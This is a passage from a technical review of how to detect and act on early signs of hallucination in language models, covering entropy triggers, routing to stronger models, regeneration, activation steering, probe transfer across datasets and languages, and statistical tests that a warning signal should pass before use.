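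Entropy has worked less well as a trigger. In *L-RAG* (2026), a system that retrieved further text only when entropy was high was 78.2% accurate, against 77.8% for standard retrieval on every question, but it skipped only 8% of the retrievals. A stronger retrieval method, used every time, reached 79.8%. One reason, offered in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), is that entropy reflects both missing knowledge and inherent randomness, and a search helps only with missing knowledge.

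### Passing the question to a stronger system

Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, used entropy to decide when a question needs more than a few retrieved passages. Their router, EDAR, works as follows:

1. A small classifier sends questions about a whole document straight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the full text.
2. For other questions, Llama 4 Maverick starts to answer from retrieved passages.
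3. The system averages the token entropy over the first 30 tokens of the answer.
4. If the average is above 1.2, it discards the draft and sends the question and the full documents to Gemini.

The warning therefore comes after the answer has begun, and a short answer might already be complete. The system has to hold back those 30 tokens.

Olufadewa and colleagues first examined 2,000 retrieval-backed answers about financial filings. They found that 94% of answers with entropy below 0.6 were grounded in the facts, while 72% of those with entropy above 1.8 were fabricated. They plot the fabrication rate across the range of entropy but do not say how many answers fell above the threshold of 1.2, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The test also favored entropy as a signal, because it included misleading passages designed to raise entropy.

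Of 100 high-entropy failures inspected, 67 came from bad retrieval, in which the top passage was related to the question but contradicted the facts. Repeating the same search might return the same passage, so reading the full documents is more promising.

EDAR sent 18.2% of the questions to Gemini, with these results on two tests of long documents:

| System | LongBench v2 | Infinity-Bench | Seconds per question | Cost per question |
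|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 41.2% | 36.8% | 1.2 | not reported |
| EDAR | 56.9% | 51.4% | 9.8 | $0.024 |
| Full documents every time | 58.4% | 52.1% | 48.5 | $0.082 |

EDAR was nearly as accurate as the most expensive system at under a third of the cost. It gained 15.7 points on LongBench, whereas sending 18.2% of the questions at random would have gained only about 3.

The gain is surprisingly large, however. If EDAR escalated 18.2% of the LongBench questions, Gemini would have had to turn at least 86% of them from wrong to right to add 15.7 points, yet it answered only 58.4% of all LongBench questions correctly. EDAR may have escalated more questions on LongBench than on average, or its re-ranking of retrieved passages may have improved the answers it kept. The experiment also changed both the model and the amount of text at once, since Gemini had more text than the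 model that wrote the drafts.

If there are few enough alarms, a person can review the flagged answers instead of a stronger model, but human review does not guarantee a correction. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, cite a randomized trial in which flawed model outputs lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI. Reviewers may therefore do better if they consider the question before reading the flagged draft.

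### Generating the answer again

Software can also stop the model, delete the doubtful words and let it continue from an earlier point. The software has to go back far enough to remove the original error. Huang notes that once a model has named the wrong person, adjusting the later words may only produce a fluent sentence about that person.

A fresh answer comes from the same probabilities as the old one. Let q be the chance that an answer to a given prompt is right, and let h and f be the detector's rates on different answers to that prompt. Regenerating once corrects a flagged error with probability q and spoils a flagged right answer with probability 1 − q, so accuracy changes by

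q(1 − q)(h − f)

A warning at the end of prefill cannot distinguish between answers to the same prompt (section 5), so h = f and regenerating gains nothing on average. For regenerating to help, the warning has to depend on the particular answer, as the probability of the answer's first token does.

The gain is also small when the model is usually wrong. In the sampling experiment from section 2, Akarlar drew 20 completions of "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Three were right, and the 17 wrong ones typically named Yangon instead of Naypyidaw. With a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one retry would raise the chance of a right answer from 15% to 23%. A majority vote among the samples would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

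#### How early the course is set

Akarlar also tested how much of the risk is already present when the prompt ends. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token predicted how often each of the 61 prompts led to a fabrication, with a correlation of 0.776. But the probe seems mostly to have distinguished between kinds of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 among the 22 prompts about invented things, −0.20 among the 14 with false premises, and a statistically insignificant 0.45 among the 14 factual prompts. The prompt sets a general level of risk, and when it can lead to either a fabrication or a sound response, the first sampled token usually determines which one occurs.

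Akarlar then tried to turn wrong answers into right ones, and right answers into wrong ones. To correct a wrong answer, Akarlar replaced its hidden state at one layer and one token with the state from a right answer to the same prompt, then let the model continue. This corrected 33.3% of wrong answers at the best of 28 layers and 16.0% on average across all layers. The reverse replacement made 87.5% of right answers wrong at its most effective layer and 68.5% on average.

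Corrections also had to come early. At layer 20, their success rate fell from 29.2% at the first step after the split to 12.5% two steps later. That is close to the 10.4% of right answers Akarlar got by simply sampling again.

That 10.4% also weakens the comparison. These prompts favored wrong answers from the start, so any disturbance that made the model choose again would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Akarlar ran no control that put an irrelevant state into a right answer. The rates are also noisy, because each comes from 24 trials. The same correction, at layer 20 and the first step, succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in three separate runs.

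### Detecting a reasoning error without repairing it

When a model reasons at length, a warning may come well before the final answer, which leaves more time to respond. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 using only the hidden state from the first reasoning step. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.634 to 0.840, because the test used only 89 solutions. A classifier given only the words of the first step reached 0.59.

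They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after each attempt, with majority voting, which does not use the probe, for comparison:

| Response | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the "error" direction (best strength) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choose the solution with the lowest risk score out of 12 | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
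| Take a majority vote among 12 solutions | 60% → 75% | 70% → 75% |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Ask it to revise only the wrong solutions | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Blend in hidden states from a right solution, in equal parts | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

Even with a perfect detector, which no real system has, revising only the wrong solutions corrected just one in 40 of the smaller model's errors. A better warning therefore could not have made revision much more useful.

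Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can help detect errors but does not cause them and cannot be used to correct them. The experiments support the claim about correction better than the claim about cause. A blend that reduces accuracy to zero shows that the edit disrupted the model, but it does not show that the signal plays no part in the model's errors. In the same test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although this seems to be only two more correct answers out of 15.

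A simpler explanation for the poor results from choosing among 12 solutions may be that the probe, like the image probes in section 5, partly detects hard problems. That does not help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. Over 200 problems, the smaller model's probe had an AUROC of 0.95. But on 18 problems that the model solved in some attempts and not in others, the scores of right and wrong solutions differed by only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

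A system could still use a signal that detects hard problems to decide when to call a stronger model, since this requires only detecting that a problem is hard. Yuan and colleagues did not test this response.

### Editing the model's activations

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output in a chosen way. The vector often comes from a probe, on the assumption that moving a state toward the side the probe classifies as "sound" will produce a sound answer.

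Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added the vector at one layer, just before the answer began, at six different strengths. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single fabrication. This is odd, because strong random changes should occasionally produce a right answer by luck. The edit may have hardly affected the answers. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) similarly reports that, in medical models, changing the neurons that revealed fabrications did not reliably change whether the answers were correct.

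Steering also cannot add a fact that the model never learned. It is more likely to work when the prompt contains the right answer and the model only has to use it.

#### Suppressing ten concepts

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2B summarize 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (fabricated). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool from section 4 that splits a hidden state into features, to find which concepts were active in the middle of Gemma while it read each article. These concepts predicted with 73% accuracy whether a summary's score would be above or below the median.

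They then set the ten most predictive of the 16,384 concepts to zero. Among the 252 summaries with the worst original scores, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that features of the prompt can influence later fabrication as well as predict it. Yuan and colleagues did not show such an influence.

But the score after the edit, 0.72, is still high, and Suresh and colleagues report no result for the other three-quarters of the summaries, where the edit could have done harm. Because they picked the worst summaries after scoring them, almost any change to the model would probably have lowered the average, and they do not report a comparison with ten random concepts. A summary can also get a better score by saying less. In one example, the summary produced after the edit avoided an invented completion date by giving little more than the article's topic.

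#### Steering only when a detector fires

Tripathi and colleagues added a gate, so that the size of the edit depends on a detector:

h′ = h + a·g·d

Here h is the original activation, d is the steering direction, a is its strength, and g is the detector's output, which ranges from 0 (no sign of trouble) to 1. In the experiment, two Gemma models received patient records, and simulated users insisted on false claims about them. The smaller model held to the record longer than before in 551 of 600 conversations and gave in earlier in 12. The larger model held to it longer in 487 and gave in earlier in 48.

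The detector for false claims triggered on only about 4% of normal questions, and the answers to them barely changed. But users put pressure on the model in all 600 conversations, so these counts are weak evidence of how well the method works when pressure is rare. The detectors also check the user's latest message for false claims and pressure, which is easier than predicting a fabrication that the user didn't prompt.

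Applying such edits more widely can make answers worse. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering at more points in a solution changed more of the 512 test answers, but mainly increased the number that got worse. A possible reason is that, in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a common steering method whose strength depends on the hidden state pushed sound reasoning 39% as strongly as faulty reasoning.

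### Net benefit in a web agent

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports how many errors steering fixes and how many valid outputs it breaks. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that operates live websites. At each step, the model has to choose an action from a list in its prompt. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it invented an element not on the list, such as a search box.

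They steered every action in their test, without a gate, at three moments. The last two columns apply their rates to 1,000 actions and subtract the valid actions broken from the invented ones fixed, counting both equally and ignoring running costs:

| Moment and strength | Fixed | Broken | Net, base rate 32.6% | Net, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, 20 | 36.6% | 1.5% | +109 | +4 |
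| End of prompt, 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% | +62 | −82 |
| Just before the element's name, 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | +143 | +22 |
| Just before the element's name, 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | +231 | −24 |
| As the name begins, 40 | 46.3% | 19.4% | +20 | −161 |

Steering worked best just before the model named the element. Steering at the end of the prompt gave more lead time but fixed fewer errors, and waiting until the name began broke more valid actions. The best strength depends on how often the model invents actions. At strength 40, steering just before the name does more harm than good when fewer than 7.6% of actions are invented.

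In that case, it would help to steer only the actions that a probe flags. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. If its scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a hit rate of about 46% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If flagged actions respond to steering like the others, steering only those would change the result at a 5% base rate from −24 to +13. At the original base rate of 32.6%, it would reduce the gain from 231 to 124, because the probe would miss more than half of the errors.

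These estimates are rough because, judging from the percentages, the tests included only about 41 invented actions and 130 valid ones. Even where the table shows 0.0%, the true rate could be about 2.3%, which would cancel the gain of 22. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list in a different format, the share of errors fixed fell from 85.4% to 58.1%.

An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, even if it doesn't advance the task. A few lines of code could check each finished action against the list, with no false alarms, and make the model generate another if the action isn't listed. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare steering with this simpler check.

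## What tests should a warning signal pass before anyone relies on it?

The benefit of a warning depends on the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and developers usually take both from a benchmark. A benchmark can make a detector look better than it is because the questions reveal which answers will be wrong, because the labels contain errors, or because there are too few examples. The first four tests below check for these problems, and the fifth checks whether the warnings improve the final answers.

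| Test | What to do | Reason to reject the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shortcuts | Compare it with classifiers that see only the question's text or length | It does no better than they do |
| 2. New data | Apply it, without retraining, to datasets, topics and languages absent from its training | Its AUROC falls toward 0.5 |
| 3. Labels | Have people recheck the flagged answers and a sample of the rest | The labeling errors are as large as the rate being measured |
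| 4. Sample size | Compute intervals for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate | The intervals include unacceptable rates |
| 5. Use | Fix the threshold, run the detector silently, then randomize the response | The final answers are no more accurate |

### Test 1: Does the question alone predict the error?

The image probes in section 5 may have scored well partly by recognizing difficult topics. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several shortcuts of this kind. On the Mintaka question set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

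Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. The ParaRel dataset includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and its answer key lists only "physics", so "mathematics" counts as a fabrication although it is also correct. A probe can score well by flagging every question about a person's field.

The approximate question-side effect (AQE) measures how well a detector could do through such shortcuts alone:

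1. Llama answers the questions, and a script labels each answer right or wrong.
2. A probe learns to predict the errors from Llama's hidden states at the start of the answer.
3. A second classifier learns to predict the same errors from the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that reads only the question.
4. The second classifier's AUROC is the AQE. The probe's AUROC minus the AQE estimates what the probe learned about Llama itself.

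The encoder is too small to store many facts, and nothing in it depends on what Llama knows. Even so, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 on such data may have learned nothing about the model it probes.

Seo and colleagues then tested the detectors on topics absent from the training data. For Mintaka, they also removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions. The last row of the table uses the average probability of the most likely first tokens when Llama has to answer in one word.

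| AUROC, Llama 3 (8 billion) | ParaRel, same topics | ParaRel, new topics | Mintaka, original | Mintaka, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (AQE) | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| First-token probability | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.755 |

The probe was far ahead on familiar ParaRel topics, but the first-token probability was slightly better on new ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same reversal. On new ParaRel topics, its probe scored 0.687 and its first-token probability scored 0.745. On a third set, which asked for descriptions instead of short answers, the probe stayed ahead on new topics. Some of the advantage probes had over entropy in section 5 might therefore disappear on short questions about unfamiliar topics.

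The subtraction in step 4 is less reliable than the baseline. On ParaRel it gives 0.06 for familiar topics and 0.13 for new ones, although the training data were the same. AUROCs do not add up like shares of a whole, and a baseline of 0.83 leaves little room for improvement. The encoder may also recognize famous names, and fame is a legitimate clue to what a model knows. It is safer to treat the AQE as a score to beat.

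A developer should report the detector's AUROC beside those of several baselines that predict hallucinations from the question alone, using its length, its words, a sentence encoder's output, or its topic and type. The developer should also report the detector's AUROC within each topic (section 5).

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows why this comparison has to be repeated for every model. He compared probes on the last prompt token with four baselines that used only the prompt. The most generous baseline also used the question's category (familiar fact, obscure fact or recent event). On his own set of 784 questions, a probe for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. On the obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

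On balanced samples of two trivia sets, the same model's probe led by 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA. The probe for Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, led by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA. Model size does not explain the difference, since the probe for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters led by only 6 points on PopQA.

Part of the probe's lead on Llama came from predicting refusals. Llama declined 63% of the PopQA questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers. Without them, the leads were 21 and 18 points. Predicting a refusal doesn't help warn of fabrication, so a developer should leave refusals out of the test. Small leads are also weak evidence here, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. The probe would tend to come out slightly ahead even if the hidden states contained no signal.

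Detectors that read the finished answer should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the answer's length. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of an "observer", a separate open model that reads a document, a question and an answer it did not generate. On RAGTruth, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. Their best probe reached 0.894, and 0.881 when they compared only answers of similar length, so it passes this test.

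### Test 2: Does the detector work on new data?

#### Fourteen collections, one model

*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a prompt-time probe trained on one collection of questions works on another. The probe is a logistic classifier that takes the last prompt token's hidden state, a vector of 2,560 numbers, from one chosen layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

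Nine of the collections contained medical questions from sources such as official health pages, exams and patient forums, with no passage supplied. The other five were reading tests, in which the answer was in a passage. Each collection supplied about 650 questions, including about 130 for the test set. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded the medical answers against reference answers, and a word-overlap rule graded the reading answers.

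The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of question:

| Training data and input | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| One collection, tested on itself | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One collection, tested on another | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections of the same kind, 2,560 numbers | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The same, 250 random numbers | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| The same, 250 selected numbers (best method) | 0.689 | 0.807 |
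| The same, question's words only | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| The same, prompt length only | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| The other kind of question | 0.489 | 0.500 |

Across the 72 medical pairings averaged in the second row, the AUROC ranged from 0.378 to 0.808. A probe trained on the target collection beat the transferred one in 49 pairings, and the transferred probe did at least as well in the other 23. The medical probes were also weak before any transfer, and the one trained on a patient forum called MedRedQA scored below 0.5 on its own collection.

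Training probes on several collections at once removed most of the drop in performance. These probes did about as well on an unseen collection as probes trained on that collection, which averaged 0.637 for medical questions and 0.759 for reading.

Jafar and colleagues then tried to improve these probes by keeping only the 250 numbers in the hidden state that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The best selection methods raised the AUROC by 0.062 for medical questions and 0.044 for reading. But random sets of 250 numbers raised it by 0.050 and 0.026, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

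A probe with 2,560 weights and about 2,600 training examples can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so most of the gain probably came from using fewer weights. One selection method favored numbers that separated the classes about equally well in every collection. Only 11% of the numbers it chose for medical questions pointed in the same direction in all eight training collections, because its formula didn't account for direction. Keeping all 2,560 numbers and stopping training early worked about as well as selecting a subset (0.691 and 0.795).

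Rathmayr and colleagues found the same with their observer probes. With default settings, probes that used the full hidden state had test AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights more heavily, raised these to 0.89 to 0.90. Anyone who claims that particular parts of a hidden state signal fabrication should therefore compare them with a random selection of the same size and with a well-regularized probe.

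Transfer between medical and reading questions failed, with an average AUROC of 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other. The two kinds of question differ in subject, in grading and in whether they include a passage, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

Adding a few labeled answers from the new medical collection to the training data did not fix the probe. One to ten answers lowered the average AUROC from 0.619 to between 0.604 and 0.615, and 50 raised it only to 0.641. Matching the training data to the statistics of about 97 unlabeled prompts from the new collection raised one medical probe's AUROC from 0.657 to 0.691 but lowered the best reading probe's from 0.807 to 0.793. Much of the medical gain came from MedRedQA, whose test set contained only eight errors.

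An "unseen" set may also overlap with the training data. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-identical pairs of questions in two medical sets that drew on the same exam. Leaving both sets out of training hardly changed the average results, but a developer has to look for such pairs to know whether they affect the results.

#### New data with old shortcuts

A detector can pass a test on new data because the shortcuts it learned in training also work there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in question-answering models trained on SQuAD, one of the passage-based collections from section 5. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by how little they relied on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near the question's words in the passage.

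The two rankings correlated at only 0.09 for Natural Questions and 0.25 for SearchQA, compared with 0.70 for held-out SQuAD questions, so familiar data revealed more about the models' shortcuts than these two unfamiliar datasets did. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Although these were question-answering models rather than fabrication detectors, four of the datasets are also among Jafar and colleagues' reading tests, so Test 2 cannot replace Test 1.

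#### From English to Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between languages. They put 772 questions about common misconceptions to six open models in English and Arabic. A small neural network then learned to detect fabrications from the models' hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The AUROC values were:

| Model | Arabic answers, trained on Arabic | Arabic answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on Arabic |
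|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Aya 23 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| Ministral | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| ALLaM | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| SILMA | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |

For Phi-4-mini, changing the language made almost no difference. For Aya, a detector trained on English worked nearly as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic, but a detector trained on Arabic failed on English. For SILMA, which its developers optimized for Arabic, the transferred detectors did worse than guessing.

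Alansari and colleagues averaged the measurements over finished answers, so their results concern detection after the fact rather than early warning. They also rescaled the measurements in each language using the whole test set. A live system would have to collect a batch of answers in a new language before it could do the same.

#### Where transfer held

Kazei trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another without retraining, using his own questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The Llama 3.2 probe's lead over always guessing the more common label fell from 19 to 15 percentage points. The probes for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 did worse than that guess on average. Kazei suspects Llama's probe transferred better because the model had been trained to decline questions it tended to get confidently wrong, but he did not test this.

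The observer probes also transferred unevenly. Rathmayr and colleagues trained them on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, another dataset of accurate and fabricated answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but a third of its test answers are summaries, so the probes can transfer poorly even to a task that both datasets include.

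Changing the model that wrote the answers mattered much less. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of RAGTruth's six models out of the training data, the AUROC for that model's answers changed by no more than about 0.02. This is encouraging for anyone checking a hosted model's output, although all six models date from 2023.

### Test 3: How many of the labels are wrong?

The measured false-alarm rate depends on a grader's decisions about which answers are sound. Suppose that a share ε of the answers labeled "sound" are really fabrications. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured false-alarm rate is

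(1 − ε)f + εh

where f is the true false-alarm rate and h is the hit rate. Even a perfect detector, with f = 0 and h = 100%, would appear to have a false-alarm rate of ε.

Consider a detector with f = 1% and h = 50%, and a grader that misses 20% of fabrications and wrongly rejects 4% of sound answers. The measured rates then depend on the base rate:

| Base rate | Wrong "sound" labels (ε) | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured hit rate |
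|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 30% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 45% |

The grader makes the measured false-alarm rate five times too high when fabrications are common. When they are rare, nearly half of the answers it labels "fabricated" are sound, and the measured hit rate falls by almost half.

Grading errors can instead make a detector look better than it is if the grader and the detector make the same mistakes. Suppose the detector flags 95 of 950 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The grader wrongly rejects 38 of those 95, and no other sound answers, because both tend to treat obscure claims as errors. The test then counts these 38 false alarms as hits and reports a false-alarm rate of 57 in 912, or 6.3%. The labels in Obeso and colleagues' study (section 5) carry this risk.

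Current graders are not accurate enough to measure a rate of 1% on their own. In Alansari and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with a human expert on 91.1% of 180 answers, half of which it had labeled fabricated and half sound. If its mistakes were equally common in both halves, ε would be 8.9%, and the detector in the example would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

The reference answers can also contain errors. An automated web check of 400 questions about recent events in Kazei's set flagged 22 for a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. The number of answers counted as wrong also depends on the grading rule. Of the 650 reading answers in Jafar and colleagues' test sets, 274 were wrong under a rule that required an exact match, but only 133 under one that required a modest overlap in words.

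The remedy is to have people check every flagged answer, whatever the automatic grader's label, without seeing that label or the detector's score. This gives a direct count of the false alarms. Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers gives an estimate of how many fabrications the detector missed and how many sound answers there were in total.

### Test 4: Are there enough examples?

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent sound answers is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

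f ≈ 3 / n

Zero false alarms in 300 sound answers supports a false-alarm rate below about 1%. If the detector raises one false alarm, the same claim requires about 475 answers, and if it raises two, about 630. Kazei applied the "rule of three", which covers the case of zero errors, to his grader. A Claude model agreed with the grader on all 30 answers, which shows only that the two disagree on less than about 10% of answers.

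Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. For a margin of error of ±E at 95% confidence, the number of sound answers is

n = 1.96² f(1 − f) / E²

For f = 1% and E = 0.5 percentage points, n is about 1,500.

The hit rate is often harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because fabrications are rarer than correct answers. Estimating a hit rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 fabrications. If 5% of answers are fabricated, finding that many means labeling nearly 7,700 randomly chosen answers. In the peer-review test from section 6, Claude raised 3 false alarms on 1,141 error-free reviews, so its false-alarm rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.8%. It caught 17 of 20 errors, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The trained Qwen model caught all 20, but its true hit rate could still be as low as 83%.

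AUROC is also imprecise when a test set contains few errors. Three of the medical collections in Jafar and colleagues' study had only 8 to 10 errors in the test set. With 8 errors and 122 correct answers, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.91. For one of these collections, a probe trained on the collection itself scored 0.479, while a probe trained on the other eight collections scored 0.833.

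When nearly every answer in a test set is a fabrication, the false-alarm rate is uncertain because there are few sound answers to measure it on. On HalluScore, an Arabic set of difficult questions, Alansari and colleagues' detector for Phi-4-mini had an F1 of 0.978 but an AUROC of only 0.570. If 197 of the 206 test answers were fabrications, a detector that flagged every answer would have the same F1, with a false-alarm rate of 100% measured on only nine sound answers.

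These calculations assume that the answers are independent. If 300 sound answers come from 30 users who each asked ten similar questions, the effective number is smaller. With a correlation of 0.2 between false alarms for the same user, it is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, so zero false alarms would support only a rate below 2.8%. Many benchmarks also contain groups of similar questions. Kazei generated his questions from 21 templated files, so near-duplicates can appear in both the training and test sets. Jafar and colleagues avoided this in their reading tests by keeping all questions about a passage in the same set.

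The required sample sizes apply separately to each group that matters. To show a false-alarm rate below 1% in each of ten subjects, a developer needs at least 300 sound answers per subject.

### Test 5: Do the warnings improve the final answers?

#### Fixing the threshold and running silently

Before testing, the developer should write down the detector's version, its threshold and the planned response, and then leave them unchanged. Choosing the best of many settings on the test data makes that setting look better than it is. Rathmayr and colleagues estimated that this effect was small for their best combination of detectors, 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1, but they had 2,700 test answers, and the effect could be larger with fewer.

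A detector with a fixed threshold can also perform worse than its AUROC suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all the test answers, but only about 0.40 on those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained unsupported content. Part of this drop comes from the lower base rate, which reduces precision even if the detector is unchanged (section 6).

Next, the detector runs silently on live traffic, recording its alarms without acting on them. The share of answers it flags should be

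πh + (1 − π)f

where π is the base rate. With π = 5%, h = 50% and f = 10%, that is 12%. If the detector flags 25% of live answers instead, either fabrications are much more common than expected or the false-alarm rate has risen. Checking a sample of the flagged answers, as in Test 3, shows which. The silent run also measures how long each check takes and whether the alarm comes before the user would have seen the claim.

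#### Randomizing the response

A silent run can't show whether acting on a warning helps. Comparing flagged answers that the system acted on with unflagged ones would be misleading, because flagged questions are harder. Instead, the system should act on a random half of its alarms and ignore the rest, and graders who don't know which half an answer belongs to should assess the final versions. If users continue the conversation after an answer, it is better to randomize whole conversations.

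Randomizing only the flagged answers requires much less grading. Suppose the detector above triggers a search that corrects 60% of the flagged fabrications and spoils 5% of the flagged sound answers. Accuracy among flagged answers then rises from 79% to 88%. An experiment needs about 590 graded answers for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, and the detector would flag that many out of about 4,900. Overall accuracy rises only from 95% to 96%, so an experiment that randomized all traffic and graded every answer would need about 12,800 answers.

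If a system responds to a warning by declining to answer, the grader should count withheld correct answers separately, since declining can raise accuracy among the remaining answers without helping users (section 7). The detector experiments in sections 2 to 7 used benchmarks, stored answers or simulated users, and none randomized the response to a warning on live traffic.

#### After an update

A warning signal has to be tested again on each new version of the model, with new labels, because the new version will give different answers. A probe on the model's own hidden states also has to be retrained, since the numbers in those states no longer have the same meaning. An observer probe may still rank answers as well when another model writes them, but its precision will change if the base rate of hallucinations changes.

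Smaller changes can matter too. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained some probes with the observer at one numerical precision, a setting that affects speed and memory use, and ran them with it at another. The mismatch lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Small open models and the models people use

The studies behind these tests cover few models like the ones in wide use:

| Study | Models that wrote the answers | Parameters | Written reasoning first |
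|---|---|---|---|
| Jafar and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 4 billion | no |
| Kazei | Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 | 1.7 to 4 billion | turned off in Qwen3 |
| Alansari and colleagues | six open models | up to 14 billion | no |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | no |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, four open models | up to 70 billion for the open ones | no |

Of the models tested, the 2023 version of GPT-4 is the closest to a frontier model. The best observer probe had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers, and 0.872 when combined with a detector that marks unsupported spans. Only 42 of the 450 answers were fabrications, so the combined score has a wide 95% interval, from 0.807 to 0.930. Both detectors worked on finished text.

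*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) argues that token entropy and a model's rating of its own answer are not calibrated for multi-step reasoning. Its detector tracks the hidden states from step to step and looks for the first abnormal change. One version needs the correct labels while it runs, so it only gives an upper limit on what the hidden states could reveal. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also tracks hidden states and requires the intermediate steps to be visible. Both methods therefore suit open reasoning models but not hosted ones (section 1).

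Before a hosted model produces its first token, the customer has only the prompt, so the earliest possible warning comes from a classifier that reads only the question, which is the baseline in Test 1. This classifier could still help to route difficult questions (section 7), but its developer should not present it as a measure of the model's knowledge. Tests 3 to 5 require only answers, alarms and people to check them, so a customer can run these tests on any hosted model, including reasoning models.
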